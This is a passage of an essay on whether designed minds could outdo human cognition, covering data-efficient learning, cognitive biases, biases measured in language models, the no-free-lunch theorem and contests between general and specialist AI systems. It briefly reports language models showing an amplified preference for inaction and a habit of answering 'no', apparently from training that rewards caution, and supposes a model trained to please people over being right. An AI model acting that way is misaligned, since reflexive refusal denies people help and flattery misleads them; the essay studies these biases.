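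But sharing is harder than copying. Bostrom notes that it needs a common format. With today's neural networks, developers generally have to retrain the model on the combined records, which can damage older skills. Written notes avoid this problem. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that play ARC-AGI-3 without training on the test games. They record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful bits of code in files, which another copy could read almost at once. Their best public score was 75.56 per cent, on a single graphics card.

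Copying also spreads faults. If one machine learns to wash wool at the wrong temperature, the other 999,999 will copy the mistake. A million people would make different mistakes, and some of them would notice when a neighbour's wool had shrunk.

### Will machines always need so much experience?

Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop, as evidence that AI can learn only slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so any natural limit on the speed of learning must be very high. It sees no reason machines could not come to learn from as little data as people do, or less, and notes that people themselves differ enormously in this ability. The human brain proves that a physical system can learn a language from tens of millions of words, but nobody yet knows how to give a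 machine the same starting point.

Some small systems already learn from very little data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles, with the answers to the test questions hidden. It solved 44 per cent of the original ARC puzzles but only 7 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a later model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. These systems only solve such puzzles, so they don't show that a machine could acquire broad knowledge from so little data.

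Good priors can replace some of the data, as they did for the forager. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network. They gave it hand-written detectors for the kinds of pattern that people notice easily, and let it search for the shortest rule that fitted the examples. It scored 13.33 per cent on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Such priors are much harder to write by hand for cookery or driving than for the puzzles' coloured grids.

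The ARC Prize Foundation gave a reason to think the problem is more fundamental. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that AI models reason well only in fields where they have plenty of knowledge and can check their answers exactly, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field. This contrast is too sharp, since chess masters lose most of their advantage when the pieces are placed at random. The foundation also wrote this when the best models scored below 1 per cent on its games, which models learned to play within six months.

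Developers have also had little reason to make machines learn from less data. In *Humans*, Griffiths (2019) doubted that adding ever more data and computing power would produce the generality of human intelligence. But he acknowledged a year later that getting more data is often easier, and works better, than designing good priors. As long as that is true, the large amounts of data used in training reflect what is easiest for developers more than how little data a machine could learn from. Griffiths expects machines to learn more like people where data are scarce, as in cosmology, or where a program has to adapt to a new user within minutes. Household robots will also need some ability to learn from little data, because no set of recordings can cover every home.

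## Errors of judgement as inherited faults or sensible shortcuts

People learn quickly because they start with useful assumptions, but these assumptions can also mislead them. Psychologists have described dozens of cognitive biases, which are errors that most people make in the same direction. If these errors are faults left by evolution, a designed machine could avoid them, but if they are the sensible result of having little time or information, a machine under the same limits might make them too.

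### The case that human judgement is faulty

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people judge probabilities with a few heuristics, or mental shortcuts, which are usually helpful but sometimes cause "severe and systematic errors".

In one experiment, people read short descriptions of professionals, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants heard that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others heard the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given description is of an engineer should be 5.44 times as high in the first case, because (70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44. But the two sets of participants gave almost the same answers.

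In a study by Tversky and Kahneman, participants read a description of Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability and motivation, and estimated the chance that he was an engineer. The description contained no clue to his job, so the right answer was the share of engineers in the group he came from, which was 70 per cent in one case and 30 per cent in the other. Participants said 50 per cent in both cases, though they answered correctly when they had no description at all. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people had judged how much Dick resembled a typical engineer and ignored how common engineers were, an error now called base-rate neglect.

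In another experiment, a wheel of fortune produced a number between 0 and 100. People said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than this number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the number 10, and 45 among those who saw 65. This is anchoring, in which an estimate stays too close to its starting point. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce it.

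People are also too sure of their estimates. The ranges they gave should have contained the true value 98 per cent of the time, but missed it in about 30 per cent of cases.

### Old habits in new surroundings

One explanation for such errors is evolutionary mismatch, the hypothesis that some habits of thought worked well for our ancestors but fail in modern conditions. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists outdated assumptions of this kind among the human handicaps that a digital mind could avoid.

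The way people handle probabilities gives this hypothesis some support. Foragers could count cases, but they did not encounter percentages. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites research which found that people neglect base rates less when they receive the same information as counts. Suppose 1 per cent of people have a disease, and a test detects 80 per cent of cases but also gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of healthy people. These percentages make it hard to see how likely someone who tests positive is to be ill. But out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 8 of them test positive, as do 99 of the 990 healthy people. So only 8 of the 107 people who test positive are ill, or about 7 per cent.

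The counts may help simply because they leave less arithmetic to do, in which case the improvement is weak evidence about evolution. People can also easily invent a mismatch story for almost any error, and nobody can check how well the habit served a forager.

Sotala also suggests that limited computation causes some biases, because people with higher general intelligence tend to be less overconfident and less prone to hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one knew it would happen. He also lists people's tendency to imagine non-human minds, such as God or an AI, as if they were human, even when told not to. Predicting other people was vital to our ancestors, who never had to predict an artificial mind.

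The most serious of these errors is socially motivated thinking. Sotala cites proposals that people evolved to hold socially useful beliefs, whether or not they are true. For example, someone who overestimates their chance of success may attract allies more easily. People may also react emotionally to an idea and only then look for respectable reasons. Sotala thinks that if this tendency is strong, a mind without it could be far better at finding correct theories.

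These handicaps don't all have the same cause. Tversky and Kahneman say the biases they studied don't come from wishful thinking, since several of the worst errors persisted even when people were paid for accurate answers. A cure for the overconfidence that helps people impress allies might therefore do nothing for base-rate neglect.

### When a simple rule beats a complex one

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer rejects the idea that heuristics are always second best. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate, even when gathering and processing it would take no time or effort.

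Their main example is a rule called take-the-best. Suppose someone has to guess which of two cities is larger. They rank the available clues by how often each has given the right answer, and check them in that order. As soon as they find a clue that only one city has, such as a football team in the top division, they choose that city and ignore the remaining clues.

Gigerenzer and his colleagues compared take-the-best with multiple regression on 20 sets of real data. Multiple regression is a standard statistical method that gives each clue its own weight. One task was to predict which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The researchers fitted both methods to half of each data set and tested them on the other half. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues and regression used 7.7, but take-the-best made more accurate predictions on average. Regression was better only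 on the half used for fitting. Experienced decision theorists had expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse.

The explanation comes from a formula in statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

Bias here has a narrower meaning than in psychology: the difference between the truth and a method's average prediction over many samples of data. Variance measures how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Irreducible error is the part that no reasoner could remove, because the outcome is partly random.

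Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 3 and a variance of 4, while a complex one has no bias but a variance of 16, and the irreducible error is 5. The simple rule's total error is 3² + 4 + 5 = 18, and the complex rule's is 0² + 16 + 5 = 21. With four times as much data, the variances might fall to 1 and 4. The totals would then be 15 and 9, so the complex rule would be better.

More data doesn't always reverse the result. In the city problem, take-the-best beat several machine-learning methods of the time at every sample size. But how well a heuristic works depends on the problem, and Gigerenzer and Brighton also constructed an artificial one in which take-the-best lost to a version of the same rule that does more calculation.

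This is a good defence of simple rules but a weaker one of people, because the comparisons were between formulas and don't show that people choose the right rule at the right time. A machine can also use take-the-best, and can check against old data whether regression would do better.

### Anchoring as stopping early

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths defend human judgement on different grounds. Resource rationality is the view that a mind reasons well if it makes the best use of limited time and computation. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, express this as choosing, from all the procedures *h* that the brain can carry out, the one that maximises

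expected utility of the result of *h* − expected cost of computing *h*

Utility measures how good the result is. The cost includes the other things a person could have done with the same time and attention. Lieder and Griffiths think people don't have to solve this problem every time they make a decision, because evolution and learning have usually solved it already.

Lieder and three colleagues apply the principle to anchoring in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2017). In their model, a person starts from the anchor and makes a series of small adjustments. Some go the wrong way, but on average each removes a fixed share of the remaining distance. If a fraction *r* of the distance remains after each adjustment, the average estimate after *t* adjustments is about

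*a* × *rᵗ* + *x* × (1 − *rᵗ*)

where *a* is the anchor and *x* is the estimate that unlimited thought would produce. The results from the wheel of fortune fit this formula if both groups were heading for about 34 per cent and stopped with 36 per cent of the distance still to go.

To see why someone would stop there, suppose that each adjustment removes 30 per cent of the remaining distance, and that the effort is worth making only if it removes at least four points of error. These figures are only illustrative, since the experiment didn't measure them. For someone who starts at 65, the adjustments go like this:

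| Adjustments made | Average estimate | Error removed by the latest adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0 | – |
| 1 | 55.7 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 44.6 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 41.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 39.2 | 2.2 |

The fourth adjustment isn't worth the effort, so the best policy is to stop after the third, at about 45, even though the estimate is still biased towards the anchor.

The model predicts that people will adjust less when time is valuable and more when errors matter. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) confirmed both predictions in two experiments, both when people were given the anchor and when they came up with it themselves. Earlier research had found that time pressure, distraction and alcohol also make adjustments smaller.

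It is harder to explain why anyone would base an estimate on a number from a wheel of fortune, or why paying people for accuracy didn't help. Lieder and his colleagues answer that in ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a figure is above or below 65 probably has a reason for mentioning 65. They also cite experiments in which incentives worked only if people knew which way to adjust. Both answers are plausible, but if researchers can choose the costs and the setting this freely, they could use the theory to excuse many errors.

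Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. In the planning research they review, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between the quality of a decision and the time it took.

### Which errors more computation would cure

A machine with ample computing power could avoid the anchoring in this example. If it kept adjusting as long as each adjustment removed at least 0.01 points of error, it would make 20 adjustments and finish within 0.03 of 34. But 34 is only the best estimate its knowledge allows. If that knowledge is wrong, further computation won't correct it, and if data are scarce, a more elaborate method may make the prediction worse.

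Extra computation also won't correct a bias that comes from a mind's goals. Someone who reasons to win arguments would use greater intelligence to find better arguments for what they already believe, just as a barrister with another week to prepare will write a more persuasive case for the same client. A machine would have the same problem if its training rewarded it for pleasing people instead of being right, and its developers would have to change the training to fix it.

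### Biases in language models

Language models didn't evolve from apes, but they learned from text that people wrote. According to *CogBias* (2026), a 2024 study found that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes an experiment on where such biases come from. Finetuning is the stage after pretraining, in which a model learns to follow instructions. The researchers finetuned two pretrained models on each of two sets of instructions, then checked whether 32 biases depended more on the original model or on the instructions. They also repeated the finetuning with different random settings to see how much the results varied by chance. They concluded that the biases originate in pretraining and that finetuning shifts them.

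Some biases in language models are unlike those in people. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models on 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision came in two versions that differed only in a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as an irrelevant number. Only anchoring went in the same direction as in people. On four of the other biases, all seven models leaned the opposite way. With so few questions, this reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, the effect of describing the same options as gains or as losses. The reversed effects are still biases, because an irrelevant detail changed the answer.

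Kraishan also found that models that reasoned before answering were no less biased than similar models that didn't, and that longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Telling the models to repeat every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but five are too few to be sure of the effect. The models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were well behind the best available by late 2026. They also reasoned only briefly (GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 tokens), so the test can't rule out a benefit from long reasoning.

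Other results on anchoring conflict. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites two 2025 studies in which reasoning models were less prone to anchoring, and a 2026 paper by Lou and Sun, who found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when told to ignore the anchor. But Lou and Sun compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, according to *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), and all three models are now old.

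Moral questions give the clearest example of a bias that models didn't simply copy from people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on a series of dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (preprint: *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*). In the first study, with 22 dilemmas and 285 Americans, the models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. In the second, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", a tendency people didn't have. Such a model might say both that someone should not act and that they should not refrain from acting. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models also showed both biases in more realistic dilemmas.

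The habit of saying "no" probably comes from how developers train models, perhaps from rewarding them for caution. A designed mind can therefore pick up human errors from its data and acquire new ones in training. But developers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, measure the bias and retrain the model, whereas nobody can retrain a person as thoroughly.

### How far people can correct their errors

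*CogBias* notes that a warning isn't enough to stop anchoring, and education in statistics helps only partly. Tversky and Kahneman found that researchers with extensive training avoid simple mistakes, such as thinking that black is due after a run of red at roulette, but make much the same errors as everyone else when they rely on intuition in subtler problems.

Changing the procedure can help more than trying to change the person. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to name values that the truth had only a 10 per cent chance of lying beyond, for 24 quantities such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. The truth lay beyond those values 24 per cent of the time. A second group saw typical values from the first and judged the odds directly, giving an average probability of 34 per cent to events that happened 26 per cent of the time. The error fell from 14 percentage points to 8, but the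 second group was underconfident where the first had been overconfident.

Checklists help people who know what to do but sometimes forget to do it. When eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical checklist in 2007 and 2008, major complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent of patients, and deaths from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. But the study had no comparison hospitals, and hospitals in Ontario later saw no significant improvement from similar checklists.

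Statistical formulas can replace intuition altogether, and they needn't be complicated. In the 20 comparisons that Gigerenzer and Brighton report, simply counting the clues in favour of each option also predicted better than regression, and anyone can do that on paper. People can also check their confidence by writing down their predictions and counting how many of those they gave a 90 per cent chance came true. Tversky and Kahneman point out that hardly anyone does this naturally, which may be why a lifetime of experience doesn't correct overconfidence.

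## Whether specialists must beat generalists

The statistical formulas that predict better than people each do one job. A formula for school dropout rates can't set a broken arm, whereas one person can learn to predict dropout rates, set bones and grow vegetables. If breadth always reduces skill, then people are clumsy at engineering because they are generalists, not because they descend from apes, and a designed mind that could do everything would lose skill for the same reason. Writers who believe this often cite the no free lunch theorem from mathematics.

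### What the theorem proves

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no search method beats any other on average over all possible problems. A search method is a rule for choosing where to look next, given what has turned up so far, such as an oil company's rule for deciding where to drill. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the core of the theorem as

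Σ E(Φ | *f*, *m*, *A*) = Σ E(Φ | *f*, *m*, *B*)

where both sums run over every possible function *f*. A function here is one way the values could be arranged, such as the amount of oil under each plot of land. The number of plots drilled so far is *m*, and Φ is any measure of success, such as the most oil found in one plot. E means the expected value. *A* and *B* can be any two methods that never drill the same plot twice. Even if *A* always moves towards richer plots and *B* towards poorer ones, they tie.

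A similar theorem applies to learning, where the learner has to predict values it hasn't seen. Suppose each of three points has the value 0 or 1, which makes 2³ = 8 possible functions. The learner sees the first two values and has to predict the third. The table shows how three prediction rules perform on all eight functions.

| First two values | Third value | Repeat the second value | Always say 1 | Reverse the second value |
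|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 0, 0 | 1 | wrong | right | right |
| 0, 1 | 0 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 0, 1 | 1 | right | right | wrong |
| 1, 0 | 0 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 1, 0 | 1 | wrong | right | right |
| 1, 1 | 0 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 1, 1 | 1 | right | right | wrong |

Each rule is right for four of the eight functions, and so is any other rule. Whatever the first two values are, two functions fit them, one with 0 as its third value and the other with 1, so a prediction that is right for one is wrong for the other. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. With *n* points, *k* possible values and *m* points already seen, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit what the learner has seen, and they divide equally among the *k* possible values of the next point.

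Wolpert applies this to cross-validation, which scientists often use to choose between methods. They hold back some of the data and keep the method that predicts them best. Wolpert concludes that keeping the method that predicts them worst would do just as well, on average over all functions.

### Why the real world breaks the tie

No sensible scientist would choose the worst method, because hardly anyone believes that all functions, most of which have no pattern, are equally likely. Suppose that in the example above the values never change twice in a row, which rules out 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. "Repeat the second value" is then right for four of the remaining six functions, twice as many as "reverse the second value."

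The tie breaks just as easily in search. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that if the functions in a set are equally likely, all methods tie only when the set contains every rearrangement of each function's values. With three points and two possible values, 15 of the 255 possible sets meet this condition. With four points, only 31 of 65,535 do. Real problems usually don't meet it because nearby points tend to have similar values. In a range of hills, for example, height changes gradually from one step to the next, but randomly rearranging the heights could put sea level next to the highest peak.

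Igel and Toussaint call this a "Free Appetizer" rather than a free lunch, because it means some method can be better but doesn't identify which. Wolpert agrees that people can't justify a method just by pointing out that the world has regularities. They have to know which regularities it has, because a method's success depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on. He treats the average over all functions as a tool for proofs and doesn't recommend it as a belief about the world.

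The theorem therefore doesn't favour specialists over generalists. A mind that expects nearby places to be alike, causes to come before effects and the future to resemble the past could do better than chance at geology, medicine and cooking. Its gains would be offset by poor performance in worlds without these regularities, but it will never encounter those worlds.

### A generalist made of every program

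Experience alone doesn't explain where a mind gets good assumptions. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the theorem also applies to learning how to learn. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, a mind can learn nothing about the next problem from past ones.

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary population of creatures, each born with fixed answers to 19 questions that have 19 possible answers each. Each day they face one of the questions, and those that answer wrongly die. After three days, every survivor has given three right answers. But if the population began with every combination of answers in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will get the fourth question right, the same as if they had guessed. Selection helps with new questions only if some combinations were more common to start with. They suggest that this was true of early life, because molecules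 form simple computing devices more readily than complicated ones.

Their proposed starting point is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It treats every possible computer program as a forecaster and averages all their forecasts, giving shorter programs more weight. In the simplest version, a program *b* bits long has the weight 2⁻ᵇ. Forecasters lose one bit if they gave a probability of one half to what happened, two bits if they gave it a quarter, and so on. For any program with weight *w*,

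loss of the average − loss of the program ≤ log₂(1/*w*)

If the best program for some subject is 100 bits long, the average loses at most 100 bits more than that program, no matter how many forecasts they make. Over a million forecasts, that is at most 0.0001 bits per forecast. So a single generalist could in principle come very close to every specialist that a short program can describe.

No computer can run this generalist, which would have to try infinitely many programs, including some that never finish. Wolpert also objects that such answers simply assume that short programs are likely to be right. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that every learner needs some assumption, and they defend a preference for programs that are easy to obtain from information people already have or can look up. They prove that another program can do much better than a learner with this preference only if it contains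 additional information about the data. For example, a program containing next year's football results would predict them much better, but nobody knows how to write one.

With unlimited computing, a specialist's advantage could come only from knowledge that the generalist couldn't get. Real minds and machines have limited time, memory and energy, and the better arguments for specialists rely on these limits.

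### The case for concentrating

In their February 2026 paper, Goldfeder and colleagues cite the theorem but also argue from limited resources. They say evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, with Moravec's paradox as evidence. People can learn new skills quickly, but only within the range that evolution prepared them for. Goldfeder and colleagues think the same limits undermine Hassabis's claim that brains could learn anything computable.

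They then imagine dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks. Each task's share approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. This argument works against a machine meant to do everything, but it is much weaker against one that has to do a thousand useful things, since a thousandth of a large budget may be plenty. Their point about planning is more practical. Finding a plan that works can take impossibly long in the worst case, but a system that deals with only one kind of situation can use shortcuts that avoid those cases.

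Learning one task can also make a system worse at another, an effect called negative transfer. A neural network learns by adjusting a large set of numbers called weights. If one task needs a weight to go up and another needs it to go down, training has to settle on a compromise that may suit neither. Goldfeder and colleagues write that an AI for folding proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry", because they expect a specialist to do better at each job.

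Goldfeder and colleagues would replace the goal of general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to beat people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills, because a list of skills to test would never end. Oddly, their own favourite example, AlphaFold, does poorly by this measure, because it can't learn unrelated tasks such as folding laundry. A system that could quickly become a specialist in anything would need broad knowledge to begin with. They recommend giving it generic knowledge and a model of how the world works, which makes it sound much like a generalist that trains specialists.

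Kelly (2017) had made a similar case in *The AI Cargo Cult*, published in WIRED. He compared an all-purpose mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many things but none very well. He also pointed out that machines as a class surpass people at running, lifting and cutting, although no single machine beats an average person at everything.

Tooby thought that any program that is good at one thing must be bad at others, because brains are tiny compared with the universe. A brain can only hold very compressed rules, which leave out nearly everything. A rule that keeps the information needed to judge distance has probably lost the information needed to read faces. Combining many such programs causes other problems, because they store information in different forms and sometimes prompt conflicting actions. Tooby experienced such a conflict halfway up a cliff in the Sierra Nevada, where his terror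 of falling conflicted with the need to keep moving to safety.

### What generalist species give up

If breadth has a disadvantage, we should see it in animals and plants. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a 2012 review by Matthew Forister and others for the claim that a generalist has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. They also cite a 1988 review by Douglas Futuyma and Gabriel Moreno for the claim that an organism that improves in one niche often gets worse in others. If so, selection will tend to favour organisms that closely fit their local conditions.

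Some of these trade-offs are obvious. No animal could have the best body for both flying and deep diving. Others are hard to find. Many plant-eating insects live on only one or a few kinds of plant, yet experiments have often found no tendency for insects that do well on one plant to do badly on others, contrary to what biologists expected.

This doesn't prove that there are no trade-offs. People with expensive houses also tend to have expensive cars, though anyone who spends more on a house has less left for a car. Richer people can afford more of both, and an unusually healthy insect may likewise do better on every plant. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an online reply to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, points out that people who are better at one mental task tend to be better at others, whereas the trade-off theory seems to predict that someone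 with a better memory would be worse at something else. But differences in brain health might explain this correlation even if each brain has to divide its resources.

The essay is more convincing about where the trade-offs begin to matter. It concedes that no mind can be best at everything, but argues that there is no reason to think people have already reached the point where more of one ability means less of another. Much of what brains do is keep a body alive and manage relations within a group. A machine that assists engineers, for example, would not need these abilities and could give them up to make room for others.

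Evolution sometimes favours versatility over efficiency. Many single-celled organisms make far more enzymes than they need in their present surroundings. The extra enzymes take energy to make, but they let the organism live on new foods and give random mutation more parts to combine. Skeletons have no spare bones, presumably because the demands on a skeleton are more predictable. The human brain may be more like the enzymes than the skeleton, with a large collection of mental tools that people can combine in new ways as their surroundings change. This is a guess, but it would explain why natural selection could favour a general brain over one that uses less energy but is specialised for a single way of life.

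### When one skill helps another

Transfer can also be helpful, because many tasks have something in common. A simple example shows when sharing what has been learned is better than keeping it separate. Suppose a courier company wants to estimate its average delivery time in each of two towns. The true averages are 30 and 36 minutes, and individual deliveries vary with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The company can estimate each town from its own deliveries, like two specialists, or use one pooled estimate for both. With *n* deliveries in each town, the expected squared errors are

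separate estimates: 100/*n*

pooled estimate: 3² + 100/(2*n*)

The pooled estimate has a bias of 3 minutes for each town, because it comes out at 33 on average. But it uses twice as many deliveries, so its variance is half as large. The company could also compromise by giving the other town's deliveries partial weight.

| Expected squared error | 4 deliveries per town | 100 deliveries per town |
|---|---|---|
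| Separate estimates | 25 | 1 |
| One pooled estimate | 21.5 | 9.5 |
| Best compromise | 17.7 | 0.97 |

Pooling the towns' data works better than separate estimates when data are scarce, but far worse when data are plentiful. The compromise is more accurate than either method in both cases, though with 100 deliveries per town it is hardly better than separate estimates. It gives the other town's deliveries 29 per cent of the weight when data are scarce and less than 3 per cent when they are plentiful. A generalist that shares the right amount of information between tasks can match or beat a specialist. The right amount depends on how different the towns are, and is hard to know. Tooby's bundle of programs has the same problem, since it needs a way to determine where each program is useful.

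This may partly explain why people can learn skills their ancestors never needed. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can descend miles below the surface. People have flown faster and dived deeper in vehicles they designed. No ancestor of ours flew, or built anything much more complicated than a spear, so evolution can't have selected people for aircraft design and must have selected some ability that also works for it.

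Yudkowsky and Soares compare two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes to her office and the shops, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on the routes she knows, but Beth can find her way to a new address, avoid heavy traffic and perhaps plan streets for another town. Beth can therefore do tasks nobody had in mind when she studied the map. This is an advantage over a specialist, which can only be ready for tasks its designer foresaw.

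In the comparison, Alice is also still better at her own routes. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a mature theory of what makes a mind general, or a precise way to measure generality. Human flight shows that people can learn to do something very far from their ancestors' lives, but it doesn't resolve Bostrom's doubt that they do it well by the standards of a mind designed for engineering.

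### AlphaFold and its rivals

Machines allow a more direct comparison. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the usual example of a successful specialist. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which can take months or years to measure in a laboratory. In a 2020 contest, programs had to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's typical error was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, while the next best program's was nearly three. Goldfeder and colleagues credit this accuracy to AlphaFold being designed and trained for one scientific task.

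But AlphaFold's rivals in the contest were specialists too. The result shows that a well-designed specialist can beat other specialists, but no broad system with similar resources took part. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, suggests that some breadth helps. It also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, and Google DeepMind reported that it predicted how proteins bind to these molecules more accurately than many earlier tools made for just one of those jobs. The same physics governs all of these molecules, so these tasks have much more in common than predicting protein structures and doing laundry do.

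### A contest between o1 and o3

OpenAI made a closer comparison in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The company turned o1, a general model that reasons step by step before answering, into a specialist called o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Secondary-school students at the IOI write programs to solve six hard problems, each worth 100 points.

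OpenAI first gave o1 more training on difficult programming problems. Its engineers then designed a contest strategy by hand. They split every problem into its scoring parts and had the model write 10,000 programs for each part. They ran these programs on test data that the model had also written, and grouped those that gave the same outputs. They then used a scoring formula, tuned on earlier contests, to choose up to 50 programs per problem to submit, the same limit the students had.

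The other competitor was o3, a later general model with more training and no hand-made contest strategy. It produced about 1,000 programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. OpenAI also estimated ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest website.

| System | Codeforces rating | Points at the 2024 IOI |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | – |
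| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | – |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

A gold medal required about 360 points, so o3 passed easily and o1-ioi fell far short. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi would have scored 362.14. It could write good enough programs but couldn't reliably choose which ones to submit. By contrast, o3 had learned to check its own work. For some problems it wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' answers. It also did much better than o1 at fixing faults in real software, so its gains extended beyond contests.

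The study doesn't show that generalists beat specialists when everything else is equal. Specialising raised o1's rating by 541 points, about three quarters of which came from hand-made methods for choosing programs. o3, the next general model, scored another 510 points higher, but OpenAI had trained it with far more computing power, and nobody tested a version of o3 with the same extra training on contests. The study shows more clearly that a specialist built on an older general model can soon be overtaken by a newer one.

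Goldfeder and colleagues could accept this result. They agree with the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. They argue only that a system still does better if its training concentrates on one subject. The part of o1-ioi that o3 made unnecessary was mostly human knowledge of how to win the contest.

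### General and specialist models in 2026

Specialist systems returned to the programming contest in 2026. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chip maker NVIDIA that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 IOI problems, compared with 498.27 for the best student. The run was unofficial and the organisers didn't supervise it, but the researchers kept to the students' limits on time, submissions and internet access. However, the system used up to 760 advanced chips at once, far more computing power than a student has.

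The researchers had started with Nemotron-3-Ultra, a general model, and trained it on examples of contest reasoning that another general model had written. Single attempts at the 2025 problems show how much this helped:

| Model | Share of points from one attempt |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, before contest training | 45.5% |
| After learning from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.7% |
| After learning from GLM-5.2 | 59.4% |
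| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model | 55.3% |
| GLM-5.2, a general model | 66.0% |

Contest training improved the model, but neither version matched its teacher on single attempts. Repeated attempts helped much more. Contest training had added only about 31 points to the score of the version that learned from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That version rose from 304 points to 502 when it could submit programs in five rounds and use the scores from each round to improve the next. A general model can benefit from such procedures too. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems with OpenAI's general model gpt-oss-120b by generating many programs, grouping them and ranking the groups.

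Specialising can still save a lot of computing. Ficek and colleagues gave a smaller model the same kind of training, followed by practice on automatically marked problems. The smaller model uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, against 55 billion for Nemotron-3-Ultra, but it scored 48.5 per cent on single attempts, more than the larger model scored without such training. For someone with one narrow job and a small budget, that saving may matter more than having the best system overall.

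General models also overtook specialists in contest mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialist systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of a gold medal, and took up to three days on a problem. A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35 within the students' time limit, as did an experimental general model from OpenAI. Google had given this version of Gemini extra practice in mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions, so it was not a pure generalist. General models have since worked on research problems.

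Specialist programs such as Stockfish still dominate chess. The rules never change and fast search helps enormously, so knowing about law or chemistry adds nothing. Specialist systems are also the main tools for predicting proteins' shapes and, increasingly, the weather. Mathematics and programming are different because they draw on the same abilities as many other tasks, such as following a long argument and noticing a mistake. General models seem to gain most where tasks have a lot in common.

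### Built-in modules again

Bostrom's ideal mind had human abilities plus built-in support for fields such as engineering and programming. These additions need not make the rest of the mind worse, because a system can keep its specialist parts separate and use each only when it helps.

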